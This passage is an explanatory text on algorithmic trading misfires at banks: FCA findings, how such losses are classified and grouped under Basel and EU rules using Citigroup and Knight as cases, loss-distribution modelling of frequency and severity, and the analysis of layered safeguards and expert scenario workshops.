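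The latest official evidence on banks is in the FCA's findings of 2 November 2026. The FCA's *Wholesale banks supervision* (2026) lists algorithmic trading controls as a key area for the resilience of firms and markets, along with subjects such as data loss and data management. The FCA's material on banks draws on its own supervision, risks that have materialised, and banks' internal audit findings.

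Unintended positions and undetected monitoring gaps prompted the FCA's warning, which Jakubowski reported the next day. They show that some UK banks still had weak controls four years after Citigroup's misfire. The undetected gaps may matter more, since a bank cannot report an incident that its systems never detected, and the 170 reports would miss those cases.

The warning is less favourable than the FCA's review of ten principal trading firms a year earlier, which found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten. The two groups differ in that a large bank runs many desks on systems of different ages, while a trading firm may run everything through one gateway. Mondaq's *FCA Findings Following UK Review Of Algorithmic Trading Controls* also reports that several of the self-assessments behind the earlier result lacked detail, relied on outdated policies, skipped parts of RTS 6 or did not tie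 their conclusions to evidence.

In March 2026, the FCA fined Dinosaur Merchant Bank £338,000 over its business in contracts for difference, which let clients bet on price changes without owning the asset. The firm introduced a new order system in June 2024, and clients' trading rose sharply. Its automated surveillance did not capture the new system's orders, so trades worth about $3.05 billion went through unchecked until October. The firm noticed the gap that month but did not properly deal with it until May 2025.

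This incident involved surveillance for insider dealing and manipulation, not a misfiring algorithm. But a firm could just as easily forget to connect a new system to its live risk monitor, and its staff would then see no sign of a misfire on their screens. A daily check that the monitor's order count matches the exchange's would reveal the omission on the first morning.

The largest gap in the record is near-misses. The FCA plans to collect them for AI, and its chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, has called near-miss reporting for AI agents a regulatory priority. If firms have to report the dangerous orders that an AI agent proposed and a hard block rejected, regulators could begin to compare the mistakes that controls catch with those they miss. Near-misses by ordinary algorithms might still go unrecorded. Firms with better monitoring would also report more near-misses, so the FCA would have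 to avoid treating a high count as a bad sign.

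## Recording a misfire as an operational loss

A firm's own loss records include misfires that regulators never make public, so they can be a much better guide than enforcement cases to how often controls fail and how much the failures cost. After a misfire, the firm's operational risk team has to decide what kind of loss it was, how large it was, when it happened and whether to count it as one event or several. The same misfire can look quite different in the data depending on these decisions.

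Banks take most of their rules for recording these losses from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *OPE25 Standardised approach*, a chapter of the global standards that countries write into their own law. These standards do not generally bind principal trading firms, but they can choose to use them. The EU has added detail in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1167* (2026). The regulation came into force on 23 September, according to A&O Shearman's *Final technical standards on operational risk calculation and reporting under CRR3* (2026).

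### Where market risk ends

Under the Basel standards, an operational loss related to market risk still counts as operational. The new EU regulation lists examples, including mistakes in entering or executing orders, unauthorised positions above a limit, and IT faults that prevent a firm from closing its contracts. EU law had classified the same examples as operational losses eight years earlier, in *General Provisions*, the opening chapter of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/959* (2018), which covered banks that calculated operational risk capital with their own models.

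Market risk models estimate how much a firm could lose on the positions it holds, often as recorded at the close of trading. Citigroup built up its unwanted short position in 14 minutes, so a model run on the previous evening's positions could not have included it.

A firm can estimate how much of a loss came from an error by comparing its result with what it would have earned if the system had sent only the intended orders. Citigroup meant to sell $58 million of shares but sold $1.4 billion. Selling $58 million over a day would hardly have moved prices, so practically all of the $48 million loss came from the error, including the loss on the shares it meant to sell.

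The test becomes harder to apply once staff know about the mistake. In an earlier example, a typing error left a firm with £18 million of unwanted shares, which it sold at a loss of £360,000. Suppose the head of the desk had instead kept the shares for three more days, hoping for a recovery, and lost another £540,000. The second loss looks like a market loss because it came from a deliberate decision to hold. The Basel chapter sets no cut-off between the two, so without a policy of its own, a firm leaves the desk free to choose the less embarrassing category. The firm could treat the loss as operational until it has had a fair chance to close the position, and require a written decision from anyone who wants to hold it for longer.

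### Choosing an event type

The Basel Committee sorts operational losses into seven event types, two of which cover most misfires. "Execution, delivery and process management" includes data entry errors and the misoperation of models or systems. "Business disruption and system failures" includes faulty software, so a software misfire could go in either. *How to spot outliers* (Peysakhovich and Sieradzki, 2026) puts data entry errors, badly implemented models and system faults all under execution.

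The EU's new second level of categories places "fat finger losses" under execution and failed IT changes under system failures, which resolves some of these cases. The table applies the EU categories to misfires described earlier, although the regulation did not cover any of these firms when the misfires happened.

| Misfire | Event type | EU category | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup, 2022: value typed in the wrong box | Execution, delivery and process management | Processing/execution failures | A missing price feed helped to hide the mistake |
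| Knight, 2012: old code left on one server | Business disruption and system failures | Infrastructure and system failure | A technician forgot the server |
| Goldman Sachs, 2013: wrong configuration after a software change | Business disruption and system failures | Infrastructure and system failure | Staff lifted blocks that were working |
| HanMag, 2013: zero instead of 365 in a pricing formula | Execution, delivery and process management | Model implementation and use | The formula itself may count as the faulty part |

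If HanMag's error lay in the model's own formula, it would belong to a category called "model methodology", under "clients, products and business practices". The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) requires banks to label all losses in that category as misconduct. An honest programming mistake would then be grouped in the data with mis-selling and market manipulation. The regulation also mentions errors from AI systems under model methodology, so a loss from a faulty AI trading signal could get the same label.

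Some events have moved between categories. The Basel definition of internal fraud covers acts intended to circumvent company policy, which would probably include the unapproved model changes at Two Sigma. The EU's 2026 definition requires an intention to defraud and misappropriate property, so an EU bank might have to put the same conduct in another category.

Each event gets only one type, but the EU lets a bank attach several "attributes" to it. For a misfire like Citigroup's, these would include market risk and "trading and sales". There is no attribute for automated trading, so a bank that wants to count its misfires needs its own label. Without one, it may record misfires under different types and miss what they have in common.

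### Dates, costs and recoveries

The Basel Committee requires banks to record when an event began, when they discovered it and when the loss entered their accounts. The first two dates are both 2 May 2022 for Citigroup's trading loss, but they could be many months apart for Two Sigma's model changes.

Some faults have no discovery date because nobody finds them. Peysakhovich and Sieradzki planted errors in the daily risk figures for 183 credit derivative trades at UBS, a Swiss bank. Six statistical methods detected none of the frozen values, because a number that repeats the previous day's looks normal. A rule that checked for repeated values found them all. A misfire that begins with a frozen price can easily be mistaken for an ordinary trading loss.

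The gross loss includes the direct charge to the bank's profits, money set aside for likely costs, and outside expenses directly linked to the event, such as legal fees. It excludes spending on improvements, such as programming the new basket limit. In July 2022, the PRA ordered a review of Citigroup by an outside expert, who analysed the misfire, assessed the controls on equities trading and compared them with the regulator's expectations. The bank would probably have had to split the cost of this review, including the analysis of the misfire in the gross loss and leaving out the wider assessment of controls.

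A recovery is money that arrives later from a third party, such as an insurance payment, and the bank may deduct it from the loss only after receiving it. An exchange's decision to cancel trades does not fit this definition neatly, because it undoes a trade instead of compensating for it. In the EU, a bank does not record any part of a loss that it recovers within five working days. If a misfire like Goldman's happened at an EU bank and the exchanges cancelled the trades that quickly, the bank would probably record only the $38 million it finally lost, and the entry would not show that it had faced a possible loss of $500 million.

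A bank cannot exclude a loss just because it has fixed the fault. Its supervisor may approve the exclusion of an event that is no longer relevant, but the Basel Committee expects this to be rare, and supervisors consider whether the cause could recur elsewhere in the bank. Citigroup would find it hard to argue that its error could not recur, since a trader on any desk can type a number into the wrong box.

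### Citigroup's losses as one event or several

Citigroup's misfire cost it $48 million in trading losses in 2022 and £61.6 million in UK fines in 2024. At $1.27 to the pound, the fines were about $78 million, more than the trading loss. *OPE10 Definitions and application* sets out the Basel definition of operational risk, which covers the fines as well as the trading loss.

Losses with a common trigger or root cause should form a single event. The difficulty is that the FCA's fine of about $35 million concerned the 2022 misfire, while the PRA's fine of about $43 million covered failings from April 2018 to May 2022. The PRA's notice also describes earlier incidents, including the unmatched purchase in May 2018 that cost the bank $2.7 million. The table shows four ways to group the same $129 million. (It leaves out a minor loss from November 2020 and the fines outside the UK.)

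| Grouping | Number of events | Largest event | Average event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 loss with both fines; 2018 loss separate | 2 | $126 million | $64 million |
| 2022 loss with the FCA's fine; PRA's fine and 2018 loss separate | 3 | $83 million | $43 million |
| Every item separate | 4 | $48 million | $32 million |
| Everything together, as the result of weak trading controls | 1 | $129 million | $129 million |

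The top row seems the most sensible, because the PRA would probably not have imposed such a fine without the 2022 misfire. Grouping everything together is too broad, because it would merge a typing error with an order that an exchange rejected for being too large. By the same logic, a bank could treat nearly every loss as the product of weak controls. Basel requires each bank to have a documented grouping policy, with independent checks that staff follow it.

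Grouping does not change the total for any year ($48 million for 2022 and about $78 million for 2024), because each loss stays in the year when it entered the accounts. It does change the number and size of events, which matter a great deal when a firm fits a model to the data.

A fine's accounting date is the date when the bank first sets money aside for it. If Citigroup had set aside £40 million in 2023, that amount would count in 2023 and only the remaining £21.6 million in 2024. Either way, a chart by accounting date would show heavy losses after the bank had added its basket limit. A manager who wants to know whether controls have improved should therefore sort the losses by the date they began.

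A subsidiary records only its own losses, so BaFin's €12.975 million fine belongs in the German unit's data and not in the London company's. The group's data should include both companies' losses.

Whether a fine is labelled as misconduct can depend on how the bank groups its losses. Under the EU's categories, the bank must use the label if it records the fine separately as a breach of regulations, but cannot use it if it records the fine as part of a fat-finger event.

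### Misfires that leave no loss

Basel sets the minimum for including a loss at €20,000 after recoveries, and national supervisors may raise it to €100,000 for larger banks. Banks add related losses together, so a fault that costs €16,000 one year and €7,000 the next exceeds the lower threshold.

Good controls can keep the loss from a misfire below the threshold. The faulty algorithm in earlier examples loses about $5,000 a second. If an automatic control stops it in three seconds, the loss is $15,000 and the bank does not have to include it. If it runs for 15 seconds, the loss is $75,000, which counts at the lower threshold but not the higher one. A bank that stops faulty algorithms faster may therefore record fewer misfires even though its software fails just as often.

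Citigroup had a serious incident of this kind in May 2021. Four months earlier, its technology team had switched off some duplicate checks in its order router, and a software bug also disabled the control that detects repeated orders. When a client's order triggered the fault, the router began sending about 600 orders a second in one share. The exchange noticed at 14:27, and IT staff had stopped the orders by 14:45, after the router had sent more than a million. At a steady rate, sending that many would have taken about 30 minutes, twice as long as the 2022 misfire. The bank's risk staff saw no alerts because the disabled control was supposed to produce them. The PRA does not mention a loss in its account.

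Loss data also omit accidental gains. If an algorithm buys too many shares and the price rises before anyone notices, the firm has no loss to record, although the control failed just as it would have if the price had fallen. The firm cannot count the profit as a recovery on another misfire either, because a recovery has to relate to the original loss.

Other people's losses count as a firm's operational losses only if the firm pays for them. The $165 million was a cost to Two Sigma because it repaid its clients. One fund sold Swedish shares near the bottom during Citigroup's misfire, but its loss would not appear in the bank's data unless the bank compensated it. If a supplier's algorithm misfires and the supplier covers the cost, the Basel Committee does not count that as an operational loss for the bank.

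Firms can fill some of these gaps by logging near misses separately and tracking *key risk indicators*, which are measures that may give early signs of trouble. Citigroup's history shows what such records might contain and how they can mislead.

| Measure | Figure at Citigroup | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Overridden warnings | 646 soft blocks on 2 May 2022 | The trader overrode them all with one click, so the count could be 1 or 646 |
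| Unapproved limit changes | About 985 changes to one limit on price quotes from January 2020 to February 2021 | Only 31 were increases |
| Value of blocked orders | $255 billion on 2 May 2022 | Includes orders rejected because of a bank holiday |
| Time to stop | Just under 14 minutes in 2022 | Firms may measure from the first alert, which can come much later than the first wrong order |
| Orders still able to trade when staff stopped the misfire | $24.6 billion in 2022 | The algorithm might have taken all day to trade them |

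The last measure is perhaps the most useful. Citigroup lost about 3.4% of the value it sold by mistake. At the same rate, selling the remaining $24.6 billion would have cost it roughly another $840 million, and probably more, since such large sales would have pushed prices down further. A near-miss log that includes this figure shows the danger far better than the $48 million loss in the accounts.

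In September 2021, Citigroup's auditors found that its second line was not reporting key risk indicators specific to electronic trading. In January 2022, about three months before the misfire, the PRA criticised Citigroup's self-assessment for not addressing how the bank would use past losses and near misses to decide which manual controls to automate first.

### Pooling losses across the industry

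Severe misfires are rare at any one firm, so banks also share their loss data. ORX, an association of financial firms, collects loss data from its members and returns the pooled data without the firms' names. ORX's *Operational Risk Reporting Standards 2011* (2012) sorts losses by business line, event type, product and process, with extra details for large losses.

Like a firm's own records, the pool includes losses that never led to a fine, but members may group the same kind of event differently. A typing error and a software fault in the same shares could carry the same codes if one member follows Peysakhovich and Sieradzki's reading of the event types. Because the data are anonymous, a bank also can't easily judge whether another bank's controls resembled its own. Small trading firms such as HanMag, which a single misfire can put out of business, are less likely to be members than large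 banks.

Definitions also change. In June 2012, for example, ORX added disputes over intellectual property and licence agreements to "improper business or market practices". An increase in that category afterwards might reflect only the new wording. The EU's 2026 categories will cause a similar break in the data, because banks must apply the seven main types to losses since 2016 but need not apply the detailed categories to losses before 2025.

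Supervisors also want more detailed data. In April, the European Banking Authority (EBA, 2026) proposed that banks report operational losses individually twice a year, which could let supervisors compare misfires across banks. In August, it proposed requiring banks to use forward-looking tools alongside their loss data (EBA, 2026). The consultation on the August proposal closes on 31 December, according to A&O Shearman's *EBA consults on RTS on operational risk management framework* (2026).

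### Telling the regulator

A firm may have to report an incident long before it knows the loss. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to report major IT incidents. The first notice is due within four hours of the firm classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after the firm becomes aware of it. The firm then files a fuller report and a final one.

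DORA covers incidents that compromise a firm's systems. A faulty software release on the scale of Knight's would probably qualify. Citigroup's typing error is a more doubtful case because the order system mostly carried out the trader's instructions, although the missing price feed complicates the question. A firm would be unwise to spend the first four hours debating whether an incident qualifies.

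The UK's equivalent rules are final but do not yet apply. The FCA's *PS26/2*, published in March 2026, sets a start date of 18 March 2027 for a regime shared with the PRA and the Bank of England. Until then, UK firms are bound by older duties, chiefly the FCA's Principle 11, which requires them to be open with their regulators and disclose anything those regulators would reasonably expect to know. A misfire large enough to move a market meets that test.

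From March 2027, firms will submit a single report through the FCA's online portal, whichever of the three authorities supervise them, according to A&O Shearman's *UK regulators final policy on operational incident and third-party reporting* (2026). *FCA Policy Statement on operational incident and third party reporting* states that about 90% of the firms that only the FCA regulates will use a "standard" level of reporting, and larger firms will report in more detail. Near misses will stay outside the new regime and under Principle 11, according to TLT's *New FCA operational incident reporting rules*, a law firm's summary. If a firm's hard block catches a $444 billion basket, the firm will therefore still have to judge whether the FCA would want to know.

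Morgan Lewis' *Looking Ahead* (2026) points out that the UK regime will run alongside DORA and the rules on data protection and market abuse. A group with desks in London and Frankfurt could therefore owe several reports on one misfire. It might file them within hours, book the trading loss that month and pay a fine two years later, with a different department handling each step. If every department uses the same reference number from the first day, the firm can later connect the fine to the mistake that caused it.

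## Estimating how often misfires happen and what they cost

A firm that has recorded its misfires consistently can estimate its future losses from them. It needs to estimate both *frequency*, the number of misfires in a year, and *severity*, the cost of each one. Small misfires provide plenty of data, but the large ones, which matter most to the firm's survival, are rare.

### The loss distribution approach

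Banks usually combine frequency and severity with the *loss distribution approach*, a method borrowed from insurance. The total loss in a year is

Z = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N,

where N is the random number of events that year and each X is the random cost of one event. In the standard version, the costs are independent of each other and of N.

According to *Analytic Loss Distributional Approach Models for Operational Risk* (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2011), modellers usually treat the frequency and size of losses separately because different factors affect them. Growth increases the number of losses, for example, while inflation increases their size. Similarly, a firm that doubles its number of algorithms should expect more misfires, and one that speeds up its kill switch should expect each misfire to cost less.

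Suppose a firm averages one misfire costing at least $1 million every two years. Modellers usually draw the yearly number of such misfires from a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur at random at a steady average rate. About 61% of years would then have none, 30% would have one and 9% would have two or more.

The cost of each misfire could follow a *Pareto distribution*, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x million dollars is x^(−a). A lower value of a, the *tail exponent*, makes huge losses more likely. With a = 1.2, about 6% of these misfires would cost more than $10 million and 0.4% would cost more than $100 million.

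Shevchenko (2008), in *Estimation of Operational Risk Capital Charge under Parameter Uncertainty*, describes how to simulate a firm's total loss in a year. The computer draws a number of events for one imaginary year, draws a cost for each and adds up the costs. It repeats this at least 100,000 times and sorts the years by total loss. With 100,000 years, the 100th largest total is the estimate of the 99.9% quantile, the loss that the firm would exceed in one year out of a thousand.

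Banks once used this figure to calculate their required capital. Regulators no longer allow this, but banks still use the method for their own capital estimates and for stress tests, according to *Modeling dependency between operational risk losses and macroeconomic variables* (Selvaratnam, Bastide and colleagues, 2025).

### A shortcut to the one-in-a-thousand-year loss

When the tail is heavy, a terrible year usually contains one enormous loss and not several moderate ones. The *single-loss approximation*, which Horbenko, Ruckdeschel and Bae (2010), in *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk*, use in place of a simulation, therefore looks for the size of loss that occurs once in a thousand years. With one event every two years, the firm has to solve

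0.5 × x^(−a) = 0.001,

which gives x = 500^(1/a) million dollars.

| Tail exponent | Average cost of a misfire | One-in-a-thousand-year loss, with one misfire every two years | The same, with one misfire a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $3 million | $63 million | $100 million |
| 1.2 | $6 million | $177 million | $316 million |
| 1.0 | No finite average | $500 million | $1 billion |

Doubling the frequency raises the estimate by a factor of 1.6 to 2, while lowering the severity exponent from 1.5 to 1.0 raises it by a factor of at least eight. Opdyke (2014) writes in *Estimating Operational Risk Capital with Greater Accuracy, Precision, and Robustness* that severity typically affects the result far more than frequency does.

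The approximation works only for heavy-tailed losses. It also leaves out the ordinary losses in the same year as the large one, which would add a few million dollars to the first two rows.

### Why a few losses cannot settle the exponent

Suppose the firm has ten years of records containing five misfires, which cost $1.2 million, $1.5 million, $2.2 million, $4 million and $15 million. The standard estimate of the exponent is the number of losses divided by the sum of their natural logarithms (in millions of dollars), here 0.91. The one-in-a-thousand-year loss is then about $900 million. If the largest misfire had cost $5 million instead of $15 million, the exponent would be 1.14 and the estimated loss about $230 million. Stopping one algorithm a few minutes sooner could have made that difference. *Bank capital for operational risk* describes operational risk models as fragile because small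 changes in the data have dramatic effects on the output.

More data would improve the estimate only slowly, because the standard error of the exponent is roughly the exponent divided by the square root of the number of losses. Telling an exponent of 1.2 from one of 1.5 with 95% confidence takes about 60 losses, which would take this firm 120 years to accumulate.

The firm also has to choose the shape of the curve. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the losses follow a bell curve, can have the same median and the same one-in-ten loss as a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.2. The two are hard to tell apart with few records, but for the firm in this example the lognormal gives a one-in-a-thousand-year loss of about $36 million, against $177 million for the Pareto. *On the Selection of Loss Severity Distributions to Model Operational Risk* (2021) warns that capital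 estimates can jump from year to year just because the best-fitting family of curves has changed.

Pooling data from many banks gives a larger sample. Moscadelli's *The modelling of operational risk* analysed about 47,000 losses from 89 banks, 5,132 of them in trading and sales. *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2016) reports an estimated tail exponent of about 0.85 for those trading losses, and an exponent below 1 implies an infinite average loss. With that exponent, the single-loss approximation gives a one-in-a-thousand-year loss of about €4.6 billion for a bank with 50 trading losses a year.

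Separate fits to trading losses at four large banks in 2001 produced exponents from about 0.85 to 2.4. In the example above, exponents in that range would give answers from $14 million to $1.5 billion. All these trading figures also include fraud, settlement errors and legal claims, so they are a rough guide to misfires.

Cirillo and Taleb object that no bank can lose more than it is worth, so they cap losses at the bank's value, which makes the average finite. For a bank worth €100 billion, they estimate that the worst one in a thousand trading losses would average about €646 million. The cap on losses from a misfire may be much lower than the bank's value, since a working exposure limit would stop the algorithm long before it lost that much. But the limit can fail, and a small firm can reach its cap quickly, as HanMag did.

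Pooled data can also mislead. Horbenko and colleagues point out that a 99.9% quantile read directly from 5,000 losses depends on the largest five, so five freak events can make it meaningless. Nobody can be sure whether such events could recur. Pools also record only losses above a threshold, which ranged from €20,000 for ORX members to $1 million for one commercial database. A firm that mixes pooled losses with its own smaller ones will have too many large losses in its sample.

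Even a firm's own records omit losses below a threshold. *Addressing the Impact of Data Truncation and Parameter Uncertainty on Operational Risk* (2009) found that a model that ignored the threshold could significantly underestimate the 99.9% quantile. *On the Selection of Loss Severity Distributions to Model Operational Risk* recommends that banks at least count the losses below it. For misfires, this would take little effort.

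### Allowing for uncertainty about the exponent

Errors in the exponent do not cancel out in the loss estimates. Suppose the true exponent is 1.25, making the true one-in-a-thousand-year loss $144 million, and the firm is equally likely to estimate 1.0 or 1.5. The exponent is right on average, but the two loss estimates, $500 million and $63 million, average about $280 million. Opdyke showed this by simulation. In one realistic example, using data cleaner than any real bank's, 1,000 estimates of a true figure of $391 million averaged $640 million, with a standard deviation of more than $834 million.

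Shevchenko appears to reach the opposite conclusion, that a bank that ignores uncertainty in its parameters may hold too little capital, but the two papers answer different questions. Opdyke measures how far an estimate is, on average, from the figure calculated with the true exponent. Shevchenko asks how much capital a bank should hold when nobody knows the exponent. He draws a plausible exponent and frequency at the start of each simulated year, and then the losses. If exponents of 1.0 and 1.5 are equally plausible, the one-in-a-thousand-year loss is about $265 million, compared with $144 million for an exponent known to be 1.25.

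Shevchenko's question seems the right one for deciding how large a cushion to hold. Opdyke's result is a strong reason not to treat a year-to-year change in the estimate as a change in risk.

### A model that includes the stop

Nothing in the loss distribution approach depends on who can press a kill switch or how fast it works. A firm that halves its time to stop will see the benefit in its loss data only after years of cheaper misfires. To estimate the benefit sooner, it can calculate severity from its causes:

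loss = value of unwanted trades per minute × minutes to stop × cost of unwinding, as a share of that value.

Published cases give a rough idea of the inputs.

| Misfire | Unwanted trades | Time to stop | Average per minute | Loss as a share of unwanted trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, 2012 | $6.65 billion | About 45 minutes | $148 million | 6.9% |
| Citigroup, 2022 | $1.4 billion | Just under 14 minutes | $101 million | 3.4% |
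| Everbright, 2013 | 7.27 billion yuan | 2 seconds to send the orders, minutes to cancel the rest | Too uneven to average | 2.7% |

The cost of unwinding varies by a factor of less than three. At Everbright, the software had sent every order before anyone could respond, so a faster trader could have prevented only part of the loss. A limit on total order value would have prevented far more.

Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average, so stopping after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $50 million if the rate had been constant. The rate may well have varied, because positions may have grown fastest at the opening, when the first orders arrived, and large positions usually cost proportionately more to unwind than small ones.

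| Assumption about Knight | Loss if stopped after five minutes |
|---|---|
| Losses built up at a constant rate | $51 million |
| Positions grew steadily, but the percentage cost of unwinding rose with the square root of their size | $17 million |
| Half of the positions built up in the first five minutes, with a constant percentage cost | $230 million |

A firm can narrow this range for its own systems because it knows how fast its algorithms can trade. It should measure the rate at the busiest time of day.

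The time it takes to stop an algorithm is also random. Suppose a fault like the one in earlier sections, which loses $5,000 a second, occurs four times a year. The probabilities below are invented.

| What stops it | Chance | Time to stop | Loss | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic throttle | 90% | 20 seconds | $100,000 | 3.6 times a year |
| Risk monitor | 9% | 5 minutes | $1.5 million | About every 3 years |
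| Technology team, after a long search | 1% | 45 minutes | $13.5 million | Every 25 years |

The average cost is $1.44 million a year. If the firm lets the risk monitor act alone, and this cuts the five minutes to one, it saves about $430,000 a year. But the $13.5 million loss remains as large and as frequent. To reduce the worst losses, the firm has to either make the long search rarer, for example by requiring staff to stop an algorithm when they cannot find the cause, or add a separate limit that caps the position. A manager who judged the kill switch only by the average time to stop could see that figure improve every year without the firm becoming much safer.

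### Safeguards in layers

A misfire becomes expensive only if every safeguard misses it. Suppose a firm has three safeguards: a pre-trade control, an automatic throttle and a risk monitor. If each misses one misfire in 20 and the misses are independent, all three will miss the same misfire one time in 8,000 (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05). A firm with 40 misfires a year would then have one get past all three once in 200 years, on average.

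If a tenth of each safeguard's misses come from a shared cause that disables all three, that cause would let through 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 of misfires. Independent misses by all three would add 0.045³, or less than 0.0001. The total is about one in 200, so the same firm would have an uncontained misfire about every five years. Reliability engineers call this calculation the *beta-factor model*, after beta, the fraction of failures that are shared.

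A fourth safeguard of the same quality would cut the rate to about one in 3,900 if it were completely separate from the other three, but it would hardly help if the shared cause disabled it too. A firm should therefore spend its money on a safeguard that uses a different price feed, server and login, even if it is cruder than the existing three.

The shared fraction is hard to measure, and no regulator publishes one for trading controls. But shared causes are common in the published cases. At Citigroup, a software bug in 2021 and the missing price feed in 2022 each disabled two safeguards at once. A wrong risk figure can likewise undermine every limit and report that uses it. Peysakhovich and Sieradzki cite JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, whose risk model for credit derivatives showed about half the true exposure for several months.

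A firm can estimate the fraction from drills. It could disable one safeguard on a test system and count how often the others miss a planted fault. In the example, a safeguard usually misses 5% of faults, but it misses about 14% of those that another safeguard has already missed. A firm that finds the same miss rate in both cases has some evidence that its safeguards are independent.

*Phase Transitions in Operational Risk* (Anand and Kühn, 2007) builds a mathematical model on this difference between unconditional and conditional failure rates. In the model, each process in a bank needs support from others and is more likely to break down when they do. Under some conditions, the network can jump from mostly working to mostly broken. The result is theoretical, and each step in the model represents a day, so it may describe a slow decay of controls better than a misfire that lasts minutes.

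In *A Dynamical Approach to Operational Risk Measurement*, Bardoscia and Bellotti (2012) model a process that produces a loss only if random errors, plus the effects of failures elsewhere, exceed what the bank spends on preventing them. Suppose random errors average $1 million and follow an exponential distribution, and prevention absorbs the first $3 million. About 5% of errors then cause a loss. If a broken transaction control elsewhere adds $2 million to each potential loss, the share rises to 37% until somebody repairs the control. The model captures the danger of leaving a broken control in place, but a bank would struggle to express the value of a kill switch as a single dollar threshold.

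### Asking experts

When firms have too little data, they use *scenario analysis*, in which experts estimate how often a severe event could happen and what it would cost. A typical workshop on misfires might bring together a trader, a developer, a risk manager and someone from operations. They agree on a specific event, such as a faulty release reaching one router just before the market opens, and trace it through the firm's safeguards before making their estimates.

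The results can be very sensitive to the workshop's answers. If the firm's records suggest one misfire above $1 million every two years, and the workshop estimates how often a misfire would cost more than $10 million, those two frequencies determine the Pareto curve.

| Workshop's answer for losses above $10 million | Tail exponent | One-in-a-thousand-year loss |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 20 years | 1.0 | $500 million |
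| Once in 40 years | 1.3 | $119 million |
| Once in 80 years | 1.6 | $48 million |

Few people could say from experience whether an event happens every 20 years or every 80. A firm should therefore report the whole range, and should not ask anyone to estimate the size of a once-in-a-thousand-years loss directly.

Workshop estimates are also biased in predictable ways. Participants overrate the kind of event they have heard about recently, so a workshop held after 2022 would probably have concentrated on typing errors. They stay close to the first number mentioned, often last year's estimate, and tend to give ranges that are too narrow. A desk head whose budget bears the cost of capital also has a reason to give a low figure.

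Several checks help:

- Each expert writes down an estimate before the discussion, so that the most senior person does not set the number for everyone.
- The experts also answer questions whose answers the firm knows but they do not, such as how long the last five drills took. The firm can then give more weight to those who answer well.
- The firm asks about things people have seen, such as bad releases and overridden blocks, and calculates the rare event from those.
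- Someone adds up the scenarios. If ten separate scenarios each have a frequency of once in 50 years, the firm should suffer one of them about every five years. If it has had none in 20 years, the estimates are probably too high, since the chance of that is only about 2%.

A total built from scenarios leaves out any event that nobody thought of. Knight's staff would probably not have listed a function they had stopped using nine years earlier. The experts may catch more of these events by working backwards, assuming that the firm has lost $500 million in an hour and asking which systems could have caused it.

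In Shevchenko's formal method for combining expert opinion with data, the firm treats the expert's estimate as if it came from some years of observation. For example, an expert might expect one misfire every two years, and the firm might give this opinion the weight of four years of records, or two events in four years. If the firm then has no misfires for six years, the combined record is two events in ten years, or one every five years. The opinion has less influence as the record grows.

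This method can also account for new controls. When a firm introduces one, an expert can adjust the combined estimate, or the firm can restate its past losses as if the control had existed. A firm that restates its losses should reduce each relevant loss by the control's tested success rate and leave some chance that the control will fail. Citigroup could instead have removed the 2022 misfire from its data, on the grounds that the new basket limit would have blocked it. But firms fix the cause of each misfire, so a firm that always did this would eventually have no record of misfires.

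### Bayesian networks

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of causes and effects, with a table of probabilities for each effect given its causes. It can represent a shared cause explicitly. Suppose a price collar and the risk monitor's screen use the same price feed. The numbers are again invented.

| | Feed working (98% of the time) | Feed down (2% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| Collar misses a bad order | 3% | 90% |
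| Risk monitor misses it | 5% | 60% |
| Both miss it | 0.15% | 54% |

Over all conditions, the collar misses 4.7% of bad orders and the monitor misses 6.1%. Multiplying these rates suggests that both miss about one bad order in 350. The network gives one in 81 because it accounts for the times when the feed is down.

The firm can use the network to compare improvements. If better training halves the monitor's misses while the feed is working, one bad order in 87 still gets past both safeguards, almost the same as before. A second feed that cuts the time without prices from 2% to 0.2% reduces this to one in 390. The firm can also use the network to diagnose failures. If a bad order has passed both safeguards, there is an 88% chance that the feed was down, so staff should check the feed first.

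A Bayesian network needs many more probabilities than a firm has data for. A safeguard that depends on four other components, each either working or broken, needs 16 probabilities, and experts would have to supply most of them. The firm could get better figures for at least some of them from drills and from the trigger counts that ESMA expects it to keep. Experts are also likely to include only the links they know about, and the unknown links are the dangerous ones. By 2012 researchers had proposed several tools for modelling dependence between losses, including Bayesian networks, but Bardoscia and Bellotti saw no general consensus on how well they worked.

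### How the models have done in tests

Published tests mostly examine whether a model fits past losses or gives stable results. Dutta and Perry, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, applied different severity models to the same institutions and got materially different capital estimates, according to *Boston Fed assess op risk models*. They concluded that banks can model operational risk, with serious caveats, and that some techniques may not be suitable. Their comparison covered more than trading losses. Moscadelli fitted trading losses separately, but a good fit to past losses does not show that a model can predict future ones.

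Selvaratnam and colleagues tested predictions more directly, using a model that lets losses switch between calm and bad periods, which the standard approach does not. They ran it with and without an index of expected stock-market volatility and measured its error in predicting the level that losses should exceed 10% of the time. For process management, the event type that includes typing errors, adding the index reduced the error in all three versions that worked, in one case from 61.4 to 41.3. For system failures, which include faulty software, it increased the error in eight of nine versions.

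Those results are weak evidence about misfires. The researchers altered the bank's losses to protect confidentiality and grouped them by event type, without separating trading from other business. They fitted the model to the whole period, including the losses it was then used to predict, which makes any model look better. They also removed extreme losses. If a firm applied the same filter to Pareto losses with an exponent of 1.2 and a $1 million minimum, it would discard every loss above about $6 million.

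No one can test an estimate of a one-in-a-thousand-year loss within a career. If the true chance of exceeding the estimate were 1% a year, ten times the intended rate, a firm would still have about a 90% chance of seeing no such loss in ten years. None of these studies used actual misfires to test a model of time to stop or of layered safeguards.

A firm can test the parts of its model that describe events it observes often. Suppose the model assumes that staff stop nine out of ten faults within a minute, and the firm runs 20 surprise drills. If the assumption is right, about two drills should take longer. If six or more do, the assumption is almost certainly too optimistic, because there would be only about a 1% chance of that many slow drills if it were right.

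## From the estimate to the capital a firm must hold

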